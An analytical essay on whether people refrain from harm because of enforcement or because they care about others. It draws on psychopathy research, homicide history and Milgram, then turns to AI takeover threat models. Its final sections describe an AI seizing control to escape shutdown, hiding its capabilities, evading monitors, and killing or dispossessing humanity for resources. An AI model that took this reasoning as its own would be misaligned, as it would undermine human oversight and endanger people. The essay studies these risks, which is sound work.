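Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose work in the 1940s inspired Hare's checklist, thought that many psychopaths never commit a crime. There is little research on such people, because subjects are easier to find in prisons than outside them. In the 2021 review by Sanz-García and colleagues, 12.9% of people in samples from companies and other organisations counted as psychopaths, compared with 1.9% in samples from the wider community. The 12.9% figure comes from only three samples, with 668 people in total, and two of them used questionnaires. Still, it suggests that many people with these traits hold jobs.

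A person with no criminal convictions may also have committed crimes without getting caught. In 2001 Sharon Ishikawa, Adrian Raine and colleagues studied psychopaths recruited through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles. Some had committed crimes but had never been convicted. Under stress, their hearts sped up more than those of the convicted psychopaths, and they did better on a test of planning and mental flexibility. Perhaps they were better at noticing danger and adjusting to it. The groups were small, but we would expect these differences among indifferent people if some were better than others at estimating the risk of punishment.

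This evidence and the results of the games fit the dark-alley commenter's prediction that psychopaths mostly do harm in safer ways than murder. In another of the Greek experiments, prisoners playing public officials chose between two bids for a public project. Those who took the bigger bribe, at the expense of the project's quality, scored much higher for psychopathy than those who didn't, though only 23 prisoners played this role.

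However, some of the apparent support is circular. Lying, manipulating people and living at their expense are items on the checklist, so it is partly true by definition that psychopaths cheat others more often than they kill them. Testing the prediction requires evidence from people selected only for their lack of concern for others, and hardly any such evidence exists.

### Neither indifferent nor sadistic

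Even a very callous person may give some people's welfare a positive weight. In an experiment by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013), psychopathic offenders and other men watched films of one hand caressing or hurting another. Brain regions that are active when a person feels such touches responded less in the offenders. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt. This suggests that psychopaths' lack of empathy is less fixed than a weight of exactly zero would be, although a person can share a feeling without caring about it.

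Callousness also differs from sadism, since a sadist gives the victim's welfare a negative weight. Some people are both callous and sadistic, and Fox and DeLisi found that psychopathy correlated even more strongly with sadistic homicide, at 0.78. So some of the violence that psychopaths commit doesn't show what indifference alone would lead someone to do.

Impulsivity also makes psychopaths misleading. Suppose two men both give a shopkeeper's welfare zero weight. Each could rob him of $200, with a 1 in 100 chance of a punishment that starts in a year and will then be as bad as losing $100,000. One man counts next year's losses almost in full, so he treats the risk as a loss of nearly $1,000 and doesn't rob the shop. The other is impulsive and counts those losses at a tenth of their value, so he treats the risk as a loss of only $100 and robs it.

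The robber resembles the psychopaths whom researchers find in prison. The man who stayed at home is closer to the agent in the dark-alley argument, and he might score too low on the checklist to count as a psychopath. Someone like him probably does serious harm less often in ordinary life than studies of prisoners suggest. Those studies are much weaker evidence of what he would do if he found a chance to murder someone safely and for a lot of money, and he would be better than the robber at finding such a chance.

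## Circumstances or innate preferences as the cause of restraint

The LessWrong commenter who brought up psychopaths believed that circumstances matter more than an agent's "innate utility function". On this view, people mostly leave strangers alone because of police, witnesses and better opportunities, and most would still do so if they cared less about strangers.

Barnett had started the discussion by arguing that values matter too. He accepted that bad incentives cause a lot of harm, but pointed out that something is an incentive only if it helps people get what they want. For example, economists predict that builders would build fewer houses if a government redistributed everybody's spare housing. That prediction assumes that people will pay for a house they can live in or sell, but not for one that goes to a stranger.

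### The same game with different players

Barnett mainly argued that the outcome of a game depends on the players' values as well as the rules, so a society of saints and a society of sinners would reach different equilibria in the same game. The two farmers from the CORE Econ textbook illustrate this. If each gives the other's payoff a weight below one half, both spray and each gets a payoff of 2. If both weights are above one half, neither sprays and each gets 3.

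But the rules can produce the same change. Suppose the village fines anyone who sprays. A farmer who gives his neighbour's welfare a weight of w then won't spray if the fine is at least 1 − 2w, whatever the neighbour does. Farmers who don't care about each other need a fine of 1, those with a weight of 0.4 need a fine of 0.2, and those with a weight above 0.5 need none.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, show how the payoffs of any game with two players and two options determine the weights on each other's welfare at which the players change what they do. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has two such weights, ¼ and ⅔. Both players defect if their weights are below ¼, and both cooperate if their weights are above ⅔. In between, one cooperates and the other exploits him. Raising both players'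 weights from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore change nothing, but raising them further to 0.7 would end the exploitation.

### Why neither matters more in general

The same is true of serious harm. Suppose again that a victim's loss is valued at $10 million, that punishment is as bad for the killer as losing $1 million, and that nothing else holds him back. The table shows the gain above which he would kill.

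| | Weak enforcement (1 in 100 chance of punishment) | Strong enforcement (1 in 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight (0.001) | $20,000 | $260,000 |
| High weight (0.02) | $210,000 | $450,000 |

He never kills for $10,000 and always kills for $5 million, regardless of the weight or the enforcement. For $100,000, he kills only if both are low. For $230,000, whether he kills depends only on enforcement. For $300,000, he refrains only if the weight is high and enforcement is strong. If the high weight were 0.05 instead of 0.02, whether he kills for $300,000 would depend only on the weight.

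So there is no general answer to which matters more. With these figures, raising the weight by 0.01 deters the killer as much as raising the chance of punishment by ten percentage points, but either change affects what he does only if it moves him past his threshold. In a population, the effect depends on how many people are close to their thresholds. If a thousand people could each gain $100,000 by a murder under weak enforcement, those with a weight below 0.009 would commit it. Raising everyone's weight by 0.001 would stop only those whose weights were between 0.008 and 0.009.

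### What we can infer from peaceful behaviour

The commenter cited the rarity of murder between strangers as evidence that circumstances cause restraint, but peaceful behaviour under strong enforcement is compatible with almost any weight on others' welfare. If a man passes up $100,000 when the chance of punishment is 1 in 4, we learn only that his weight is above −0.015, so he might be slightly spiteful. If he also passes it up when the chance is 1 in 100, his weight must be at least 0.009.

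To learn more, we would have to vary the gain or the chance of punishment and see when he changes his mind. If, under weak enforcement, he refused to kill for $250,000 but killed for $300,000, the weight he gives others' welfare would be between 0.024 and 0.029. This estimate assumes that he had no rule against harming others, and that we know how likely he thought punishment was and how much he feared it.

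Nobody can run that experiment. Police strikes change the chance of punishment but also affect many other things, and laboratory games remove the danger but involve small sums. The rarity of murder therefore supports the commenter's view only if we already know from other evidence that many people give little weight to others' welfare. Otherwise, it is equally good evidence that most people care about strangers.

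### The long fall in homicide

Historical homicide rates provide a rougher test. If restraint came mainly from innate preferences, killing should be about as common in one century as in the next. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) compiles about 390 estimates of European homicide rates from before national statistics existed. Historians make such estimates by counting killings in old records and dividing by the likely population. In 1278, for instance, royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides from the previous 25 years. If the city had about 40,000 inhabitants, that was roughly 15 a year for every 100,000 people.

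| Homicides per 100,000 people a year | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | no estimate | (56) |
| 16th century | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | (32) |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | (12) |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The Italian figures in brackets are averages of fewer than five estimates. The older records have many gaps, but some of the errors make the fall in homicide look too small. In Amsterdam, perhaps only a tenth of early homicides led to a suspect appearing in court, so court records from that period miss most killings. Better medicine makes the fall look too large, since doctors today could save many people who once died of their wounds. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims survived for more than a day, and modern treatment would probably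 have saved most of that half. That might halve a homicide rate, but Eisner finds falls of tenfold to fiftyfold, and most of the fall came before medicine could do much for the wounded.

The rate in Scandinavia fell from 24 to 3 in about a century. That is three or four generations, too few for natural selection to be a likely cause. Rates can also rise quickly. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back?* describes an increase in Western countries between 1960 and 1990, which came mostly from fights between men in public places. A change in people's inborn character can't explain either shift.

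Fear of punishment may not explain the fall in homicide, although medieval killers did have little to fear. *Medieval England's murder hot spots revealed in new 'killer map'* (Independent on Saturday, 2025), which covers more recent work by Eisner and his colleagues, reports that most killers in fourteenth-century London, York and Oxford went unpunished. Oxford had about 100 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and its male students were among the most frequent killers. But homicide didn't fall fastest where states were most powerful. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 people and remained violent, while England had few armed forces and became peaceful early. Eisner thinks the fall corresponds better with the growth of trust, among citizens and in the state, than with coercion.

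The decline of honour may have been just as important. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and lived respectably afterwards. He gained a good deal by the killing, because he would have lost his reputation if he had ignored the insult. Once neighbours stopped despising men who ignored insults, a man who cared no more about his rivals than Oechen did had much less reason to stab one.

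Most of the killings that disappeared had begun with quarrels, often over drink or women, and in two of the London cases of 1278 over a game of chess. The long fall in killings is therefore good evidence that circumstances affect how often people kill, but poor evidence about planned murders for money.

### Differences between countries today

Homicide rates still vary widely from place to place. *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, a summary from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, gives rates per 100,000 people of 15 in the Americas, 12.7 in Africa, 2.9 in Oceania, 2.3 in Asia and 2.2 in Europe. Gangs and organised crime account for about half of the homicides in the Americas, compared with 22% worldwide. The rate in the Americas is nearly seven times Europe's, more likely because more people there can profit from killing a rival, or expect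 a rival to kill them, than because they care that much less about strangers.

Comparisons between countries can't prove that circumstances cause restraint, because people who grow up in different places may well have different values. Changes within one country are more informative. El Salvador had more than 100 homicides per 100,000 people in 2015 and about 2 in 2024, according to official figures, which leave out some killings. Salvadorans' concern for others can't have grown enough in nine years to explain that fall. But the government imprisoned more than 1% of the population, so some of the fall may come from locking killers up rather than deterring them.

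### Milgram's obedience experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram changed people's circumstances in an experiment. An experimenter told volunteers in New Haven to give another man a stronger electric shock after each mistake he made in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although the man had pounded on the wall and then fallen silent. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted had predicted that about one person in a thousand would go that far.

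Milgram had paid the volunteers for turning up, so they gained nothing by continuing. Anyone who gave the man's welfare positive weight had a reason to stop. A volunteer who gave it no weight had only one reason to continue, which was to avoid the unpleasantness of defying the experimenter. Most volunteers did continue, so avoiding that unpleasantness was evidently reason enough for them.

Milgram then varied the situation. About a fifth of volunteers went to 450 volts when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and a tenth did when two other supposed volunteers refused to go on. When volunteers could choose the voltage themselves, only 1 in 40 chose the maximum, so probably few of them enjoyed hurting the man. Milgram recruited all these people from the same area, so the average weight they gave to a stranger's welfare should have been about the same in every version.

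Later researchers have stopped the experiment early to spare the volunteers. Jerry Burger (2009) ended it at 150 volts, the point at which the man first demands to be let out, and found that 70% of volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Volunteers who scored high on empathy showed reluctance sooner but were no more likely to refuse. In a Polish experiment by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017), 72 of 80 people pressed all ten buttons they were asked to.

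Critics doubt that the volunteers thought they were doing serious harm. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many volunteers suspected a trick. Those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific purpose, and note that direct orders usually failed. These objections make 65% a doubtful estimate of how many people would torture a stranger when told to. They don't explain the differences between the versions as easily, unless volunteers were also less suspicious in the versions where fewer obeyed.

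Even in the first version, 14 of the 40 volunteers refused to finish, although they faced the same experimenter and heard the same pounding on the wall as the others. The circumstances in the room can't explain why some refused and others didn't.

### Twin studies

Researchers study twins to find out where lasting differences between people come from. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. The simplest method estimates it by doubling the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If these correlations are 0.6 and 0.4, heritability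 is 0.4.

Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour. They attributed 41% of the differences between people to genes, 16% to the environment that siblings share, and 43% to everything else, including measurement error. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) came closer to measuring concern for others by studying teachers' ratings of callousness in seven-year-old twins. They attributed about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the average child to genes.

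These estimates assume that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the estimates are too high. Still, the true figure is unlikely to be zero, so the commenter was probably right that part of a person's utility function is innate.

However, high heritability doesn't limit how much a change in circumstances can alter behavior. In a hypothetical town with weak enforcement, everybody has one chance to gain $100,000 by committing a murder. Some people give others' welfare a weight of 0.001 and the rest give it 0.02, and the difference is entirely genetic. By the table above, everyone with the low weight kills and nobody else does, so the heritability of murder is 100%. If the town then raises the chance of punishment to 1 in 4, the murders stop, although nobody's genes or weight have changed.

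Heritability describes the differences between people in one population at one time. It leaves out influences that affect everyone in that population equally, such as laws or customs of honour. Height is among the most heritable human traits, yet average height in many countries rose by about ten centimetres over the twentieth century as food and health improved.

### How institutions change preferences

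Circumstances can also change how much weight an agent gives to others' welfare. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviews evidence that markets and other economic institutions influence people's tastes and values as well as the prices they face. If Bowles is right, a new rule can change both what people gain from harming others and how much they mind doing it.

The evidence on whether markets make people care more about others is mixed. Henrich et al. (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three experiments in 15 populations around the world. People treated strangers more fairly in places where they bought more of their food instead of growing or hunting it. Trading with strangers may teach people to treat them fairly, or fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*,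 created anonymity and market competition in a laboratory and found that both made people less concerned about others.

In a study published in 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech showed people in Bonn a film of mice being gassed, then offered them €10 to let a laboratory mouse die, and 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this group, 72% of the sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

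Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that shoppers usually face a fixed price rather than bargain, so the people who chose alone were the ones in a typical market. They also pointed out that almost the same share of mice died either way, 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% when they bargained. Among other differences between the two groups, the people who chose alone did so once, while the pairs bargained ten times and only one randomly chosen round counted.

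Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. Subjects in Zurich could divide 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many subjects were willing to take 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
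|---|---|---|
| Chose alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargained | 42% | 75% |

Bargaining made no significant difference, but repetition made a large one. Part of the effect arises because the researchers classed people in the ten-round versions by the lowest amount they would accept in any round, which gave each person ten chances to accept a low amount. If people are classed by their typical round instead, 57% in both versions would take 10 francs or less, still well above 41%.

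A fixed weight on others' welfare can't explain this. If each round has a 1 in 10 chance of counting, the expected gain and the expected harm are both a tenth as large, so a person with a constant weight should make the same choice in every round as he would in a single round that was certain to count. But 57 of the 98 people who chose alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may make people feel entitled to a selfish one in another. That could matter outside the laboratory, because someone who has an opportunity to do serious harm every day could do it by giving in just once.

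Evolution may also have shaped how much weight people give to others' welfare. Salahshour and Couzin simulate a population in which people inherit their concern for others and have more children if they get higher payoffs. A purely selfish population doesn't last if the payoff for mutual cooperation is high enough, because people who care somewhat about others cooperate with each other and defect against the selfish. When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 5, cooperation evolved once the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4. The result depends on everyone knowing exactly how much everyone else cares, so it applies much better to people who know each other well than to strangers.

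### Changing people or changing the rules

Barnett and the commenter disagreed more about causes than about policy. Barnett thought that nobody can yet change people's innate preferences much, and that the most we can reasonably hope for is a system that directs selfish people towards socially useful ends. The commenter also thought it was hard to know how to make people less selfish, but quite feasible to give selfish people more reasons to cooperate.

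One reply to Barnett was more pessimistic about rules, arguing that psychopaths will behave well out of self-interest only if they believe that almost all evil deeds lead to punishment, which is very hard to achieve. This is too pessimistic about murder for spare change, which even a tiny chance of punishment deters, and too optimistic about an heir whose gain would outweigh any punishment. Only a higher weight on his relatives' welfare or a rule against harming could protect them from him.

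A government that wants fewer murders next year can hire detectives, but it has no comparable way to make its citizens care more about strangers. The trust that Eisner connects with the fall in European homicide took centuries to grow, and no ruler planned it. Barnett says his preference for changing the system depends on this difference. If someone found a reliable way to make people less selfish, he thought it might be worth trying.

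## AI systems that could not be punished

New rules restrain people only while somebody can enforce them. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect companies to build systems so capable that nobody could fine them, confine them or switch them off. If such a system gave human welfare no weight, neither fear of punishment nor concern for its victims would keep it from harming all of humanity. No such system exists yet, so the estimates in this debate come from models and guesses, not measurements.

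### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is far more capable than people and indifferent to them. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI could burn living things for energy. The sun has far more energy, but the AI could use both. Even if it didn't burn living things, Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect the light.

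Under the rule for when an agent does harm, this AI has a small gain G and no reason to forgo it. Nobody can punish it or strike back, and leaving people alone brings it no benefit. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

Soares expects an AI to trade with people only until it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He is answering the hope that people might be more useful to an AI alive, as cows are to farmers. He says farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something better. The number of horses fell sharply when cars replaced them.

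Soares mostly assumes indifference. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues for it ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). According to the essay, an AI can come to do impressive things in two ways. It can imitate skilled people, as today's language models mostly do, and pick up human restraint along with human skill. Or it can search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. Systems of the second kind are callous unless their programmers find a way to prevent it. If the programmers try to teach such a system that lying is bad, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. The essay also claims that only this kind of system could go far beyond what people already know, and that nobody has worked out how to give it anything like human social instincts.

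Commenters replied that companies already train language models partly by rewarding results, and that these models might keep the humanlike goals they learned by imitation. The author accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless, so the argument depends on a forecast of how future systems will work.

The comparison with sociopaths is also inexact. An AI that searched for the best plan would be more like the patient man who doesn't rob the shop than the impulsive psychopaths in prison studies. It might behave well for years, and we could infer little from that about what it would do once it was safe from punishment.

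### Barnett's reply

Barnett, whose posts started the LessWrong exchange, doubts that power and indifference are enough to make killing worthwhile. He argues that most people give strangers' welfare very little weight, since they spend most of their spare income on themselves and their families. Some people and countries are also much stronger than others. Yet people mostly live in peace, and Barnett thinks the best explanation is that a legal system lets them settle disputes without violence.

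In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, then get jobs and trade their labour for property, as people do. An AI that wanted paperclips could earn wages and buy them. A violent takeover might fail, and an accomplice might reveal the plan. AIs would also have a selfish reason to protect the property of the weak, since each would become weak itself when newer models made it obsolete. People could meanwhile live on their investments and pensions.

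Peace among humans is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI with no concern for others would be peaceful too. Most people seem to follow some rule against harming others, besides obeying the law and caring a little about strangers. An AI with neither the rule nor the concern would have only the law and its own interests to restrain it.

Barnett also debated Leonard Dung, whose paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* predicts that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2100. Dung replied that the human comparison leaves out the important case, which is one person or one perfectly united group that cares nothing for everyone else and is strong enough to win. He thought it plausible that they would try to take control. Another critic pointed out that societies have often dispossessed people who consume a lot and produce little, such as landlords after communist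 revolutions. Barnett answers that nobody has shown that AIs would act as one group or abandon the law. He thinks his better argument is that AIs will probably care about people to a large degree.

### Why enemies usually have a deal to make

Barnett draws on a theory of war that doesn't require the two sides to care about each other. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions rational states have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, because fighting causes losses on both sides.

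Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. The AI has a 90% chance of winning them all in a war, and each side would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. The AI then expects 85 from war and humanity expects 5. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 85 and 95 is better for both than war, even if the AI gives human welfare no weight.

Rational enemies may still fight if each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 99%, while people put theirs at 50%. The AI will accept no less than 94 and people no less than 45, which together is more than there is to divide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks such mistakes about strength are especially likely here, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind.

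Two sides may also fight if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon allowed for a third cause, a prize that they can't divide. Powell (2006) argues that this too is a problem of trust. The two sides could toss a coin for the prize if each believed that the loser would accept the result.

The theory is less reassuring the stronger the AI is. If the AI is certain to win and would lose only 0.001 by fighting, it will accept nothing below 99.999 out of 100. A deal is still possible, but it leaves people with at most 0.001. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power for a related reason. He says models of this type don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as its advantage grows.

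### Thompson's four situations

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson tries to show that even an AI too strong to punish might refrain from harming people. He defines a misaligned AI as one that gives zero weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

In the first situation, people are still strong enough to punish theft by fining the AI, limiting its computing power or cutting off its internet access. The figures in the table are invented, but they are ranked in the same order as Thompson's payoffs.

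| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 60 | 50 |
| It steals and people do nothing | 100 | −80 |
| It steals and people punish it | −50 | −30 |

If the AI steals, people lose 30 by punishing it and 80 by doing nothing, so they punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc. But if people would lose 90 by punishing the AI, perhaps because it runs their power stations, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

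In this game, a larger harm makes punishment more likely, because people have more to lose by doing nothing. That holds for theft but not for a first strike that kills everyone who could respond.

Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that people can move to a rival AI's territory. The local AI can take everything, and people will leave, or it can take less, and they will stay. It faces the same choice as Olson's settled bandit, and takes less if it is patient enough.

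People gain from moving only if the rival takes less, for example because it needs less zinc. The AIs might also agree among themselves to leave people out. One commenter under Soares's post points out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples. Another doubts that AIs would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans.

In the third situation, one AI rules everyone and people have nowhere else to go. If the AI is patient, it only taxes them, so that they keep producing, like the settled bandit. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it can make backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might promise to limit its taxes if that encouraged people to produce more.

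In the fourth situation, the AI can deal with people only once. They can protect themselves as Leeson's villagers did, by waiting for the AI to pay in advance before producing more than they need to live on. Thompson shows that the AI will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Otherwise it ignores them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, unrestrained plunder, happens only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is a useful correction to the claim that power and indifference are always fatal, but an AI could do serious harm without unrestrained plunder. He says that an AI might enslave people, and that a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them. Such an AI would have no reason to be pointlessly cruel, but it would still keep humanity enslaved.

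### When people have nothing left to sell

Thompson's patient AI spares people because it wants what they will produce next year. The settled bandit taxed for the same reason, since taxing brought him 40 a year and plundering everything would have left him only 10 a year afterward. But if the AI could fill the plundered land with machines that yield 50 a year, it would gain more by taking everything, however patient it was.

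Thompson replies that the AI might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, so it could gain by leaving the mining to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares the idea to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if he values the biscuit at more than $77, he can buy one for less elsewhere.

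In the fourth situation, Thompson also assumes that robbing people who produce only for themselves isn't worth the trouble. That assumption makes sense if the AI wants goods that people make, but Soares's AI wants land, sunlight and atoms, which people can't withhold by working less.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing people have. It would have little reason to steal from people, but it might pollute their environment. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI.

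Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much an indifferent AI must need people's help if trade is to leave them as well off as they were before AI. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people could live as well as before on a tenth of them. If the AI could produce 80% of its output without people, it would give up as much as 20% of the resources to keep their help, so trade could leave people with the tenth they need. Once it can produce 95% alone, it will give up at most 5%, which is too little. Making the AI a thousand times more productive wouldn't change these limits, because its output with and without people would rise by the same factor.

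People can also get more by threatening to do damage. If a conflict would reduce the AI's output by another 10%, the AI would give up as much as 15% of the resources to avoid the conflict and keep people's help. But if its output then grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, that damage would be only 1% of its output, and the AI would give up at most 6% of the resources.

People may get a bad deal even when a good one is possible. If keeping them at work takes 5% of the resources and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give them about 5%, unless they would do better with no deal. A 5% share would be half of what they need to live as well as before. The bargain would be peaceful, and both sides would prefer it to a breakdown.

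Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that more capable AIs will depend less on people, bargain harder and have less to fear from them. AIs might always depend on people if new kinds of work that only people could do kept appearing. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI that doesn't need people may have less reason to harm them. If it wants nothing they own, they keep what they have. But an AI that wants land, energy and materials could make people poorer without violence, by outbidding them for these resources.

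### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Even a generous bargain may not last. Suppose people now receive 40 units a year, the AI receives 60, and people can still stop its development. If they let it continue, the total will rise to 1,000, but the AI will be strong enough to leave them only 10. Both sides would gain if it kept developing and gave people 100. The AI can promise this, but nobody could make it keep the promise later, so people stop the development and both sides get less than they would have under the deal.

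Mohseni analyses a choice like this and concludes that people should build any means of binding an AI while they can still halt it. This is difficult because the AI may later become smarter than the people overseeing it, and the binding must still hold.

People must also know when to stop an AI. In another part of the model, people would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised it, such AIs are not too common, and an AI loses little by hiding its ability. Every highly capable AI that values continuing to run then pretends to be weaker, even if it cares about people, so concealment is not evidence of indifference in this model.

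AIs' concern for human welfare may not last either. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which the versions that keep more resources make more copies of themselves. Suppose that caring versions leave people 10% of their resources and indifferent versions leave nothing. If monitors catch an indifferent version half the time and take 15% of its resources, it loses 7.5% on average. That is less than the caring versions give away, so the indifferent versions spread. An expected loss of more than 10% would stop them, but even if the AIs cared about people at first, somebody would still have to be able to punish the versions that didn't.

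### Attacking to avoid being switched off

An AI might attack because it fears people rather than because it wants their resources. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns 1 unit in each period and faces a constant chance p of a permanent shutdown. It can instead seize control, which costs it that period's earnings and a further sum C, but makes it safe forever. With a discount factor of δ, it attacks if

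C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth 50.25 and safety from shutdown is worth 99, so the AI attacks if C is below 48.75. If people cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, that limit falls to about 8. If they would never shut the AI down, the limit is −1 and the AI has no reason to attack, because all it gains by attacking is the removal of the off switch.

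Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. Trust can last only if the AI would lose by attacking. If it would gain or break even, people who understand its incentives will shut it down. As with Schelling's burglar, each side has a reason to act because the other may act out of fear.

The model assumes that takeovers always succeed, that the losses from a takeover never change, and that one AI faces one human authority, each fully aware of the other's incentives. The first assumption matters a great deal because, if a failed attempt led to a shutdown, the AI in the example would attack only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if it had nothing else to lose by trying. Barnett's point that plots can fail or leak is therefore a serious objection to applying the result to any AI that isn't overwhelmingly strong. The model also fixes the chance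 of shutdown in advance, although alarmed people would presumably raise it.

Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one that suffers an enormous penalty for seizing control. The penalty works like c, the fixed amount an agent loses by doing harm itself, rather than like a weight on others' welfare. An AI built this way could leave people alone without caring how they fared.

Patience has opposite effects in the two models. Thompson warns that if designers make AIs short-sighted for safety, the AIs may plunder people instead of taxing them. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 won't attack even if it faces a 50% chance of shutdown in every period. Both results can be right, because a patient AI has more reason both to protect people whose future work it wants and to disarm people who might switch it off.

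### The price of sparing humanity

A commenter called Paul told Soares to discuss the question in numbers. He guessed that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought keeping Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month, which makes very little difference to how much of the universe it can eventually reach.

Because the gain is so small, the threshold weight is tiny. If the AI has nothing else to consider, it will spare people as long as it would give up a billionth of its resources to keep them alive. For a person with $1 million, a billionth is a tenth of a cent. Paul points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more than that on causes such as preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well.

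Paul therefore thinks the important question is whether an AI would care about people even slightly. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that created it. But he also says it might slightly prefer people to die. When an AI would give up so little by sparing people, that slight preference could matter as much as slight concern for them.

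He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. AIs at war with each other might need Earth's resources quickly, because a few days' lead could decide who wins. A weaker AI might kill many people while taking over. In either case, the gain from killing people would be more than a billionth, so a tiny weight on their welfare wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

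The threshold is also much higher before the AI leaves Earth. If the AI has only Earth's resources and people use 5% of what it could use, sparing them means giving up that 5%. Mohseni concludes that people need an AI with nearly perfect concern for them, but uses a model of this kind, in which resources are fixed and people held all of them before AI arrived. The AI in that model also has insatiable goals, so it keeps finding more valuable uses for whatever people keep. Paul counts the resources of the whole reachable universe and requires only that people survive.

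Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share all our values. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but it might satisfy that preference by replacing people with an improved imitation. The AI would then be giving weight to something other than the welfare of actual people, so it wouldn't spare them even if doing so took few resources.

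*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives a different reply, which is that an agent may refuse to give up even a tiny share of what it has. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because you ask. However, Arnault would only be failing to help you, and it doesn't follow that he would kill you for $77. An AI that cut off Earth's sunlight would be doing the harm itself. The comparison works for an AI that could be restrained only by the weight it gives human welfare, because such an AI treats doing harm and failing to help alike.

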